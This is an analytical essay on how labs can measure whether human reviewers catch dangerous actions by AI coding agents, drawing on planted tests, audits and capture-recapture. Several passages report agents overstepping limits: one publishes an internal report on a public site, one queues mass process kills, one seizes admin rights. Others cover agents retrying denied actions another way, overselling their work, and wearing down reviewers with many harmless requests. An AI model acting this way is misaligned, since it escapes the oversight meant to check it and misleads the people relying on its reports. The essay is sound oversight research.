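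The content of the denials is better evidence. A Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, told Vorwerck that when auto mode intervened, the agent had been drifting from the original request. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to take a role with full administrative control. A careful reviewer would stop all three, so the check catches real dangers. But Anthropic picked these examples, so they can't show how often auto mode catches such actions.

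### What a fuller log would add

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can log whether each permission request was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from. A prompt that the user dismisses without answering counts as a rejection. The log includes the command only if someone turns that detail on, so a lab that leaves it off can't label its denials later. Versions before 2.1.216 also recorded some failures of the permission request itself as user rejections, so a lab's denial rate could fall after an update even if nobody behaved differently.

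The time a reviewer takes to respond is informative mainly when it is short. Claude Code has an optional trace that measures how long an action waits for permission. If someone approves a long, unfamiliar script in under a second, they almost certainly didn't read it. If they take two minutes, they may have been reading it or doing something else.

Asking reviewers why they denied an action would help separate safety refusals from other refusals, which may be the majority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented harm. Interruptions aren't denials,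 but people probably deny requests for similar reasons. However, asking for a reason makes denying more work than approving, and the reasons people give may be wrong. It also doesn't help identify harmful actions that reviewers approve, because they explain only their denials.

A record of what was on the screen shows whether the reviewer had enough information to judge the action, but not whether they read it. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A lab should fix such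 misses by changing the prompt, because retraining the reviewer would achieve little.

The log should also include the user's original request, because the same command can be dangerous or harmless depending on what the user wanted. Deleting a shared branch of a project is fine if the user named that branch, but a mistake if they only said "clean up old branches". OpenAI (2026) notes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a file changing, so defenders have to work out why. Its security staff use Codex logs that also contain the user's request and the approval decisions.

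Later reversals can expose both false alarms and misses. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a command that lets Codex users override a recent denial so that the agent can retry the action once, subject to another automated review. An override suggests that the denial was a false alarm, but an impatient user may also have allowed something dangerous. A user who undoes an action shortly after approving it may have discovered a miss, or may just have changed their mind. A decision that nobody reverses could be correct, or nobody may have looked at it again.

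A lab also needs to know what the agent did after a denial. If it did the same thing another way, the reviewer only delayed the harm. OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to work around a denial, and it interrupts the agent after three denials in a row. Retries also inflate the number of denials, since denying three attempts at the same deletion prevents at most one loss. Even when the agent switches to a safe alternative, as in four of the seven cases in OpenAI's snapshot, the log can't show whether the original action would have done any harm.

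### Actions that never reach a reviewer

A log of prompts leaves out every action the agent took without asking. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Standing permissions, which let the agent run a type of command without asking each time, have a similar effect. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow something practically equivalent, such as any Python program. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with a standing permission, so between 24% and 48% of users had effectively switched off review of shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues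 found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that begins with "python".

UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed more than 18,000 Claude configuration files from public code repositories and concluded that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. The sample is a poor guide to developers in general because, as UpGuard acknowledges, people don't usually publish their local settings files. The company also sells protection against these risks.

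A narrow standing permission, such as one for running a single project's tests, could reasonably be considered a form of review in which the user makes one decision that covers many actions. This is less convincing for broad permissions. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

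Dangerous actions that reviewers never see belong in the denominator whenever a lab reports what share of dangerous actions its reviewers stop. If a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without prompts, even perfect reviewers stop at most 75% of the total. Leaving out the unseen actions can also make a change for the worse look like an improvement. Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous actions a year, and tired reviewers see all of them and stop 400. Users then add standing permissions that let half of the dangerous actions through unseen. With fewer prompts to read, the reviewers stop 300 of the remaining 500. Their catch rate on the actions they see has risen from 40% to 60%, but they stop 100 fewer dangerous actions a year.

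Some unreviewed actions are much safer than others, so a lab should count them in separate groups. The 9,280 actions in OpenAI's snapshot skipped review because the sandbox limited what they could damage, whereas a user who turns off prompts on their own laptop may have no such protection. People also watch some of the sessions that have no prompts. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A log of approvals and denials would miss these interruptions, some of which may have stopped dangerous actions.

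## How many dangerous actions do reviewers catch when some are planted?

To calculate a catch rate, a lab has to know which of the actions its reviewers saw were dangerous. The simplest way is to use planted tests, which are known dangerous actions that the lab places among ordinary requests to see whether reviewers stop them. The resulting catch rate depends heavily on how the lab runs the tests.

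### How to run a planted test

The lab first writes the actions it will plant, preferably modelling them on dangerous actions that its own agents have proposed. Careful people should agree that each one is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an AI model labelled 125 agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human engineers may agree more than these personas did, but if a lab plants an action that half its engineers would allow, it can't tell a miss from a difference of opinion. However, if the lab leaves out disputed actions, the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than those in the reviewer's real work.

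Next, software replaces an ordinary request with a dangerous one at a random moment in a reviewer's normal session. The dangerous request should suit the task, since a database command would stand out in a session about the colours of a web page. The swap must change only the text on the reviewer's screen, so that nothing dangerous runs if the reviewer approves the request.

For each item, the lab records the decision, how long it took, and how many requests the reviewer had already answered that day. The lab should also measure the false alarm rate by having people label a random sample of ordinary requests, without seeing the reviewer's decisions, and counting how many of the harmless ones the reviewer stopped. Planting a few harmless commands that look alarming also helps measure this rate.

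The lab then has to keep planting actions, because a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 10 of 20 planted actions, the 95% range for their true catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. If they stop 200 of 400, it runs from 45% to 55%. A team that answers 10,000 prompts a week and plants a dangerous action in one of every 1,000 would need 40 weeks to collect 400 results. It could plant one in every 50 and finish in two weeks, but its reviewers would see dangerous actions much more often than usual, and people behave differently when they expect danger.

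### Ability and willingness to refuse

A reviewer may approve a planted action because it looked harmless, or because it looked slightly odd but not odd enough to refuse. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. It assumes that every request looks dangerous to the reviewer to some degree. Dangerous requests look worse on average, but some safe requests look worse than some dangerous ones, and the reviewer refuses anything that looks worse than a certain threshold.

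Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average dangerous request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. With c as the catch rate and f as the share of harmless requests that the reviewer stops,

**d′ = z(c) − z(f)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]**

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A threshold of 0 means the reviewer leans towards neither answer, and a positive threshold means the reviewer leans towards approving.

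Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of planted actions and 10% of harmless ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the threshold is 0.22. Six months later, the same reviewer stops 50% of planted actions and 1.7% of harmless ones. The threshold has risen to 1.06, but d′ is still 2.12. The reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones as well as before but now needs more evidence to stop one, so a course on recognising dangerous commands would probably achieve little.

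If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the higher threshold means that reviewers catch 0.3 fewer dangerous actions and raise 83 fewer false alarms per 1,000 requests. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous action does less harm than about 280 false alarms, which is plausible for a deleted scratch folder but clearly not for a leaked customer database.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for people who oversee AI. The framework assumes, however, that the reviewer reads every request. If the reviewer with the 80% catch rate reads only half the requests and approves the others unread, the catch rate falls to 40% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.39 and a threshold of 0.95, as if the reviewer had become less able and more lenient. Response times help to distinguish unread approvals from poor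 or lenient judgment.

### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted test of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous.

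The 143 refusals are a catch rate of 13.6%, with a range of about 12% to 16% from sampling error alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The catch rate of Anthropic's automated check didn't change with session length.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of testers behind the 5%, but if no group did better than 17%, it was at most about 300, since more would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. The 5% would then represent roughly 15 refusals or fewer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 5% and the 17% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If people who reached 50 prompts already tended to click quickly, that explains part of the drop, and the effect of the session itself is smaller than it appears.

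Giving each tester only one planted command keeps them from learning to expect a second, but it can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. If each tester had seen two dangerous commands, about 14% would have caught both in the first case and about 2% in the second. In the first case, a lab should send risky requests to the people who read everything. In the second, it should send everyone fewer prompts.

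The other large gap is the testers' false alarm rate, which Anthropic did not publish, so nobody can calculate their d′. If they also refused 3% of harmless prompts, d′ would be about 0.8, and they would judge only about 65% of commands correctly even with a neutral threshold. That would mean they had trouble recognising danger. If they refused 0.3%, d′ would be about 1.65, and they would judge about 80% correctly with a neutral threshold, which would mean they could often recognise danger but rarely acted on it.

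The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than an engineer with access to a live database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so people might miss real, subtler dangers more often. Anthropic chose the commands and has a commercial interest in the result. An independent team should therefore repeat the study with commands of its own. Still, even if the true catch rate were three times as high as the measured one, people would miss most of the dangerous commands.

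### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a much more flattering result. In a public browser game, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three.

About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players about them, so players had good reason to be suspicious of everything, and many were. They blocked a routine deletion of build files 45% of the time and a harmless change to where the project downloads its packages 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but two in five of them also blocked more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% of players approved everything. The site doesn't give an overall false alarm rate, so d′ is unknown here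 too.

The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat, because the same players faced all of them under the same rules. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that accessed things outside the task, such as stored passwords. Players approved the most-missed threat 64.7% of the time, even though the evidence was in the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt. A lab that planted only disk-wiping commands would get a high catch rate without learning how often its reviewers miss leaks.

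These players weren't a sample of working engineers. Many came from the technology forum Hacker News, and some presumably played more than once. The time limit also makes the game a poor measure of fatigue. Misses rose towards the end of a play, but the author notes that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands.

### Why people miss what is rare

Psychologists would expect roughly this difference between the game and Anthropic's study, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. This is called the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that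 found the effect with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. Experience doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Rarity seems to raise people's threshold for reporting a target without changing their ability to recognize one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Sensitivity, the measure of ability, changed by 0.13, and the range of uncertainty included zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

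In most of these experiments, 2% to 5% of cases contained a target. Dangerous agent actions may be far rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of trials and found that people are especially likely to miss exceedingly rare items. A reviewer's real catch rate could therefore be lower than the laboratory studies suggest.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A person who approves an agent's commands may likewise learn to expect no danger, because each approved command that causes no trouble makes the next approval seem safer.

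*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, attributing most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. In the study, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The two explanations overlap more than they seem to, because someone who isn't looking reports few targets and raises few false alarms, which partly shows up in the formulas as a high threshold.

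The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having them work in pairs. People found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This remedy, in effect a planted test, also raised false alarms.

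### What airports have learned from planted tests

Many countries require airports to plant tests in their baggage screening. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records the answer and gives feedback. Under European rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

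*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of these images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some had technical faults, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others were implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Since unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, the researchers conclude that the 88% figure probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch.

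A lab can check its own planted requests in the same way. Afterwards, it can show reviewers a mix of planted and real requests and ask which were planted. If reviewers can tell, they may have been watching for signs of a test instead of signs of danger.

Covert tests in the United States found a much lower catch rate. In 2015, ABC News reported that government testers posing as passengers got past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, which means security caught about 4%. This figure and the 88% can both be right, because the testers were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including the metal detectors and pat-downs, and could adapt to its weaknesses, unlike a library of stored images. In one attempt, an officer patted down a tester who had set off an alarm but missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's back, a weakness that projected images couldn't have revealed. The covert tests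 are the closer comparison for an agent that might actively try to get an action approved.

Administrative problems can also affect both kinds of test. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, found that some airports had not sent complete projection results to the national database, and recommended that the security agency collect and analyse them nationally. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says that GAO considered the results of the security agency's own covert tests of questionable value.

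Airports plant images of threats to keep screeners vigilant as well as to measure how many threats they catch. The images make threats appear more often, which should lower the screener's threshold for flagging one. This would bias a two-week trial, because vigilance may drop when the trial ends. If a lab plants items permanently, the extra vigilance becomes part of its normal review, and the measured rate remains relevant. Planting isn't always the best way to prevent misses, however. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases into screening did no better than having two people read every image.

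### Checking a finished piece of work

Someone reviewing a whole task has more time than someone approving one command, but also much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whole-task review with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants who worked at a large technology company.

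In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. With their help, it ordered a pizza correctly in eight of nine attempts. It gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Most often, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and made one up. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of the six reached the right answer.

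The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most. The comparison is weak because each format had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers.

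The third study was better controlled. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and an improved checklist display for the other four. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. It also raised average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, although the size of that increase is very uncertain with so few people.

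If the lab had asked its reviewers which display worked better, many would have chosen the new one, but a test with planted errors would have shown that reviewers caught no more errors with it. These catch rates of about 54% also came from people whose only job was to decide whether an answer was wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, and the reviewers had about five minutes for each.

Doctors reviewing a failing AI system did about as well. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians advice from an AI system as they classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

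The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also their catch rate there. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, which was supposed to stop them from simply following it. Their unassisted accuracy didn't decline, so they could still hear the difference, but many then changed correct answers to match the AI. In the last block, this group caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising, but with 24 people in each group, the gap could easily be anywhere from about −2 to 27 points. It is safer to conclude only that classifying the sounds first didn't produce the expected benefit.

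Only 12.5% of participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when directly asked about changes. This matters for a lab that measures its reviewers while its agents are working well, because the reviewers may not realise they need to look harder if a new version makes many more mistakes.

The trial has important limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the group labelled physicians. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could account for some of the decline. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen as an extra clue, but this may have confused people.

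More experienced reviewers probably catch more dangerous actions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers classified 20% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was right, both groups classified about 80% correctly. A lab should therefore report catch rates by experience. It shouldn't assume that results from newly hired testers apply to its senior engineers, or that senior engineers will catch every dangerous action.

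### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as permission prompts accumulate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that months of relying on agents also erode the skills reviewers need to notice mistakes. Their position paper draws on studies of other kinds of automation. A lab could test the claim by repeating its tests with planted dangerous actions. A catch rate that recovers every morning suggests tiredness, while one that falls from quarter to quarter suggests habit or lost skill.

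*Oversight Has a Capacity* puts fatigue into a simple model. Software gives each action a risk score, sends the riskier ones to a person and lets the others run. After n requests, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

**max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

where C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, half of what is dangerous by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

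Dangerous actions run without review if the system sends too few to the reviewer, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. With C = 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64% of actions to the reviewer. At that setting, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. With C = 50, the best setting was 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% when it sent everything.

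The model also suggests that an attacker could tire the reviewer by making an agent produce many harmless requests before the harmful one. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions were enough to give the harmful action a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 routine actions.

The benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the assumption that reviewers tire steadily, and the percentages come from 125 unusually difficult actions. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Preventing all of the later decline would have raised their overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%.

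Showing people fewer prompts would therefore make little difference unless they also read the early ones more carefully. Someone who sees five requests a week may treat each as worth reading, but neither source tested this.

The testers also may not have been tired at all. Even an alert person would learn from 50 harmless prompts that prompts are usually harmless. A lab could find out by giving some reviewers a break halfway through a long session and showing others a planted item with feedback. The problem is tiredness if the break restores the catch rate, and learned expectations if the planted item does.

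### When a planted catch rate carries over to real work

The planted tests gave catch rates between 14% and 88%, and the conditions differed at least as much as the reviewers did.

| Test | Share of cases that were dangerous or wrong | What reviewers knew | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | It was a coding study | 14% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | There were threats to find | About 67% |
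| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 50% | Answers might be wrong | 54% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 100% | The AI was supposedly 96% accurate | 58% |
| Threat images at one airport | Unpublished | There were threats to find, and feedback followed | 88% |

Anthropic's test most closely matches the work of an engineer who answers dozens of mostly harmless prompts while trying to finish something else. Such an engineer seems likely to have a catch rate closer to 14% than to 67% for commands of similar difficulty. None of these tests closely matches the work of a specialist who reviews a few high-risk changes a week and has time to investigate them, so a lab that relies on such specialists should run its own test.

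A lab's planted items need to match the real mixture of dangers, or the lab has to correct for the difference. Suppose half of the planted items are obviously destructive commands and half are attempts to reach something outside the task. At the catch rates from the game, 88% and 65%, reviewers would catch about 77% of the planted items. If nine in ten of the real dangers are of the second kind, reviewers would catch about 67% of the real dangers. The lab can easily correct for this once it knows the real mixture, but it may have the mixture wrong if it knows only about the dangers its reviewers noticed.

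Correcting for rarity is harder. A lab can plant items at different rates in different teams, such as one in 50, one in 200 and one in 1,000, and measure how quickly the catch rate falls as planted items become rarer. If it is still falling at one in 1,000, the lab should assume that reviewers would catch an even smaller share of dangerous actions that are rarer than that.

Comparisons between catch rates on planted actions carry over to real ones better than the rates themselves do. Riz à Porta and colleagues point to evidence that screeners who catch more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test, even though a third of the projected images look unrealistic. A lab can therefore be more confident that one screen design beats another, or that reviewers have got worse since last year, than that reviewers catch exactly 40% of dangerous actions. The comparisons are valid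 only if the planted actions stay equally difficult. It also helps to keep some of them from anyone who trains the reviewers or designs the screens, because otherwise scores will improve without reviewers getting better at catching real dangerous actions.

Records of real sessions provide a rough check on the planted test. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, a ratio of about 2.6. In the planted test, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the software did. Manual approval did worse in both comparisons, but the gap was much smaller in real sessions. Part of the reason may be that users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval were doing different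 work. The planted commands may also have exaggerated the software's advantage, in which case a lab that applied the planted rates directly would undervalue its reviewers.

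## How can the errors that nobody caught be estimated?

Planted tests measure how many artificial dangers reviewers catch, but the real dangerous actions that reviewers missed are among the ones they approved. A lab can estimate how many were missed by auditing a random sample of approved actions, or by having two reviewers check the same work independently and comparing what each one caught.

### Auditing a random sample of approvals

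In a random audit, someone with more time and information than the original reviewer looks again at approved actions picked by chance. Suppose reviewers answer 10,000 requests and deny 300, of which 40 prove on careful reading to have been dangerous. The lab audits 970 of the 9,700 approved actions, or one in ten, and finds 6 dangerous ones. Each of the 6 stands for ten actions, so the reviewers missed about 60. In general,

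**dangerous actions = catches + (misses found by the audit ÷ share of approvals audited)**

which here gives 40 + 6/0.1 = 100. The reviewers caught 40% of the dangerous actions and missed 60%. Six findings make for a rough estimate, and the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 130.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes the same arithmetic for counting infections in places such as retirement communities. Most tests there come from volunteers, who are more likely than others to be ill. This doesn't bias the result, because their positive tests only add to the count of known cases, and the rest are estimated from a small random sample.

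The formula uses the 40 catches, not the 300 denials. If the lab counted every denial as a catch, it would report a catch rate of 83%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) makes a similar correction for disease registries, removing false positives from the first count before adding the estimated misses.

An audit also shows what share of approved actions is dangerous, about 0.6% in this example. A low share may mean that reviewers are careful or that agents seldom propose anything dangerous. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with checking AI models' answers, derives an identity that separates the two. In the symbols used earlier, where q is the base rate and c the catch rate,

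**dangerous share of approvals = q × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − denial rate)**

Suppose reviewers deny 3% of requests, and 0.1% of the requests they approve are dangerous. If 1% of all requests were dangerous, the reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous ones. If only 0.1% were dangerous, they caught 3% of them, which is no better than denying requests at random.

A lab can't assume that its agents have the same base rate of errors as somebody else's. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions in one collection of transcripts and 0.1% in another.

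### Making audits cheaper

At five minutes each, 970 audits take about 80 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions. Lawyers have the same problem when they must show they handed over all the relevant documents in a case. They use elusion testing, which the law firm Sidley describes as reviewing a random sample of the documents that a party's search terms or reviewers had ruled out. In a patent dispute over neck fans, a sample of 2,397 documents from a set of 590,706 contained two relevant ones, according to a decision published by FindLaw. That implies about 490 missed documents in the whole set, but finding two is compatible with anything from about 60 to 1,800.

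A lab can get more from the same effort by auditing suspicious approvals at a higher rate and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose software marks 700 of the 9,700 approvals as risky, and 40 of the 60 misses are among them. The lab audits half of the risky approvals and one in 20 of the others, 800 in all. It should find about 20 misses in the risky group, each counting as 2, and one among the rest, counting as 20, which again gives an estimate of 60. A plain random audit of the same size would find about five misses. The estimate improves less than the increase from five to 21 suggests, because a third of it still rests on one miss, but the lab can learn much more about what its reviewers overlook from 21 real misses than from five.

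*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a more refined version on AI classifiers. For a model that reads handwritten digits and errs about 1% of the time, 100 well-chosen checks were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gain depends on how well the risk scores match the real errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, but using the scores and also sampling from separate groups of cases did better than random.

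Every approval needs some chance of an audit, however safe it looks. Many AI companies don't follow this rule in their monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work and people examine what the monitors flag. People can find the monitors' false alarms this way, but not their misses. Anthropic's published comparison of real sessions has a similar gap, since it covered only sessions that a safety system had flagged.

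### Who audits the auditor?

The method of Lyles and colleagues requires the lab to draw the sample after the first review ends, so that the audit can't change how reviewers behave. It also requires results for nearly every case in the sample. An auditor may be unable to judge an action if the files it touched no longer exist. Leaving such actions out could bias the estimate, since destructive actions are especially likely to leave nothing to inspect.

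The hardest requirement to meet is that auditors make no errors. If an auditor wrongly calls just 0.5% of harmless actions dangerous, the 970 audits produce about five false findings on top of the six real ones, and the estimated number of misses rises from 60 to nearly 110. A second auditor should therefore confirm every finding. Auditors also overlook real dangers, which makes the estimate too low. A lab can measure how often this happens by planting known dangerous actions in the audit sample. If auditors find 80% of them, the estimate rises from 60 misses to 75.

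Auditors should see the user's request and the contents of any script the agent ran, even if the original reviewer didn't. They should record a judgment before they see what happened afterwards, to avoid hindsight bias. Even a careful auditor may miss a danger that is spread over several harmless-looking steps, so some audits should cover whole sessions.

### Counting fish, and counting errors

Capture–recapture began as a way of counting wild animals. The Danish marine biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used it on plaice in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln described it again in 1930. Researchers catch n₁ fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch n₂ fish and find that m of them have marks. If marked fish are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, the population is

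**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

With 100 marked fish and a second catch of 80 that includes 20 marked ones, the estimate is 400.

For review, the fish are dangerous actions, and each catch is the list of those one reviewer found. Suppose two reviewers check the same requests without seeing each other's answers. One finds 40 dangerous actions, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The reviewers found 50 different ones between them, so they both missed about 10. Each list can also be used to test the other reviewer. The first reviewer found 20 of the 30 actions on the second's list, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about 67% of dangerous actions.

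Both lists must exclude false alarms. If each reviewer also wrongly stopped 30 harmless actions, with none in common, the same formula would give 70 × 60/20 = 210 instead of 60.

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects in a program before testing it, and a year later Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester. Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspections in 1992. Inspectors searched a design document separately before meeting to discuss it, and Eick and colleagues used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defects remained. Nobody knew the true number, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible,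 and the inspectors said they did.

Briand and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using eight requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects each. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each document separately. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size and compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects. Most estimates were too low. With three inspectors, a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others was typically 27% short, and most methods did worse with two. Methods with a smaller typical error were occasionally far off, and one put the total at 15 times the true number. No method was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four inspectors.

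That is discouraging for a lab whose two reviewers are a person and a piece of software. Labs also have little practical experience to draw on. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most of the software research had evaluated the method, and called for more reports of applying it.

### A case where the truth is known

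Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers allows a direct check because the researchers planted every dangerous command themselves. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
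| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the total were unknown, the formula would put it at 143 × 937/137, or about 978 dangerous commands. People and software together found 943, which would suggest that both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110.

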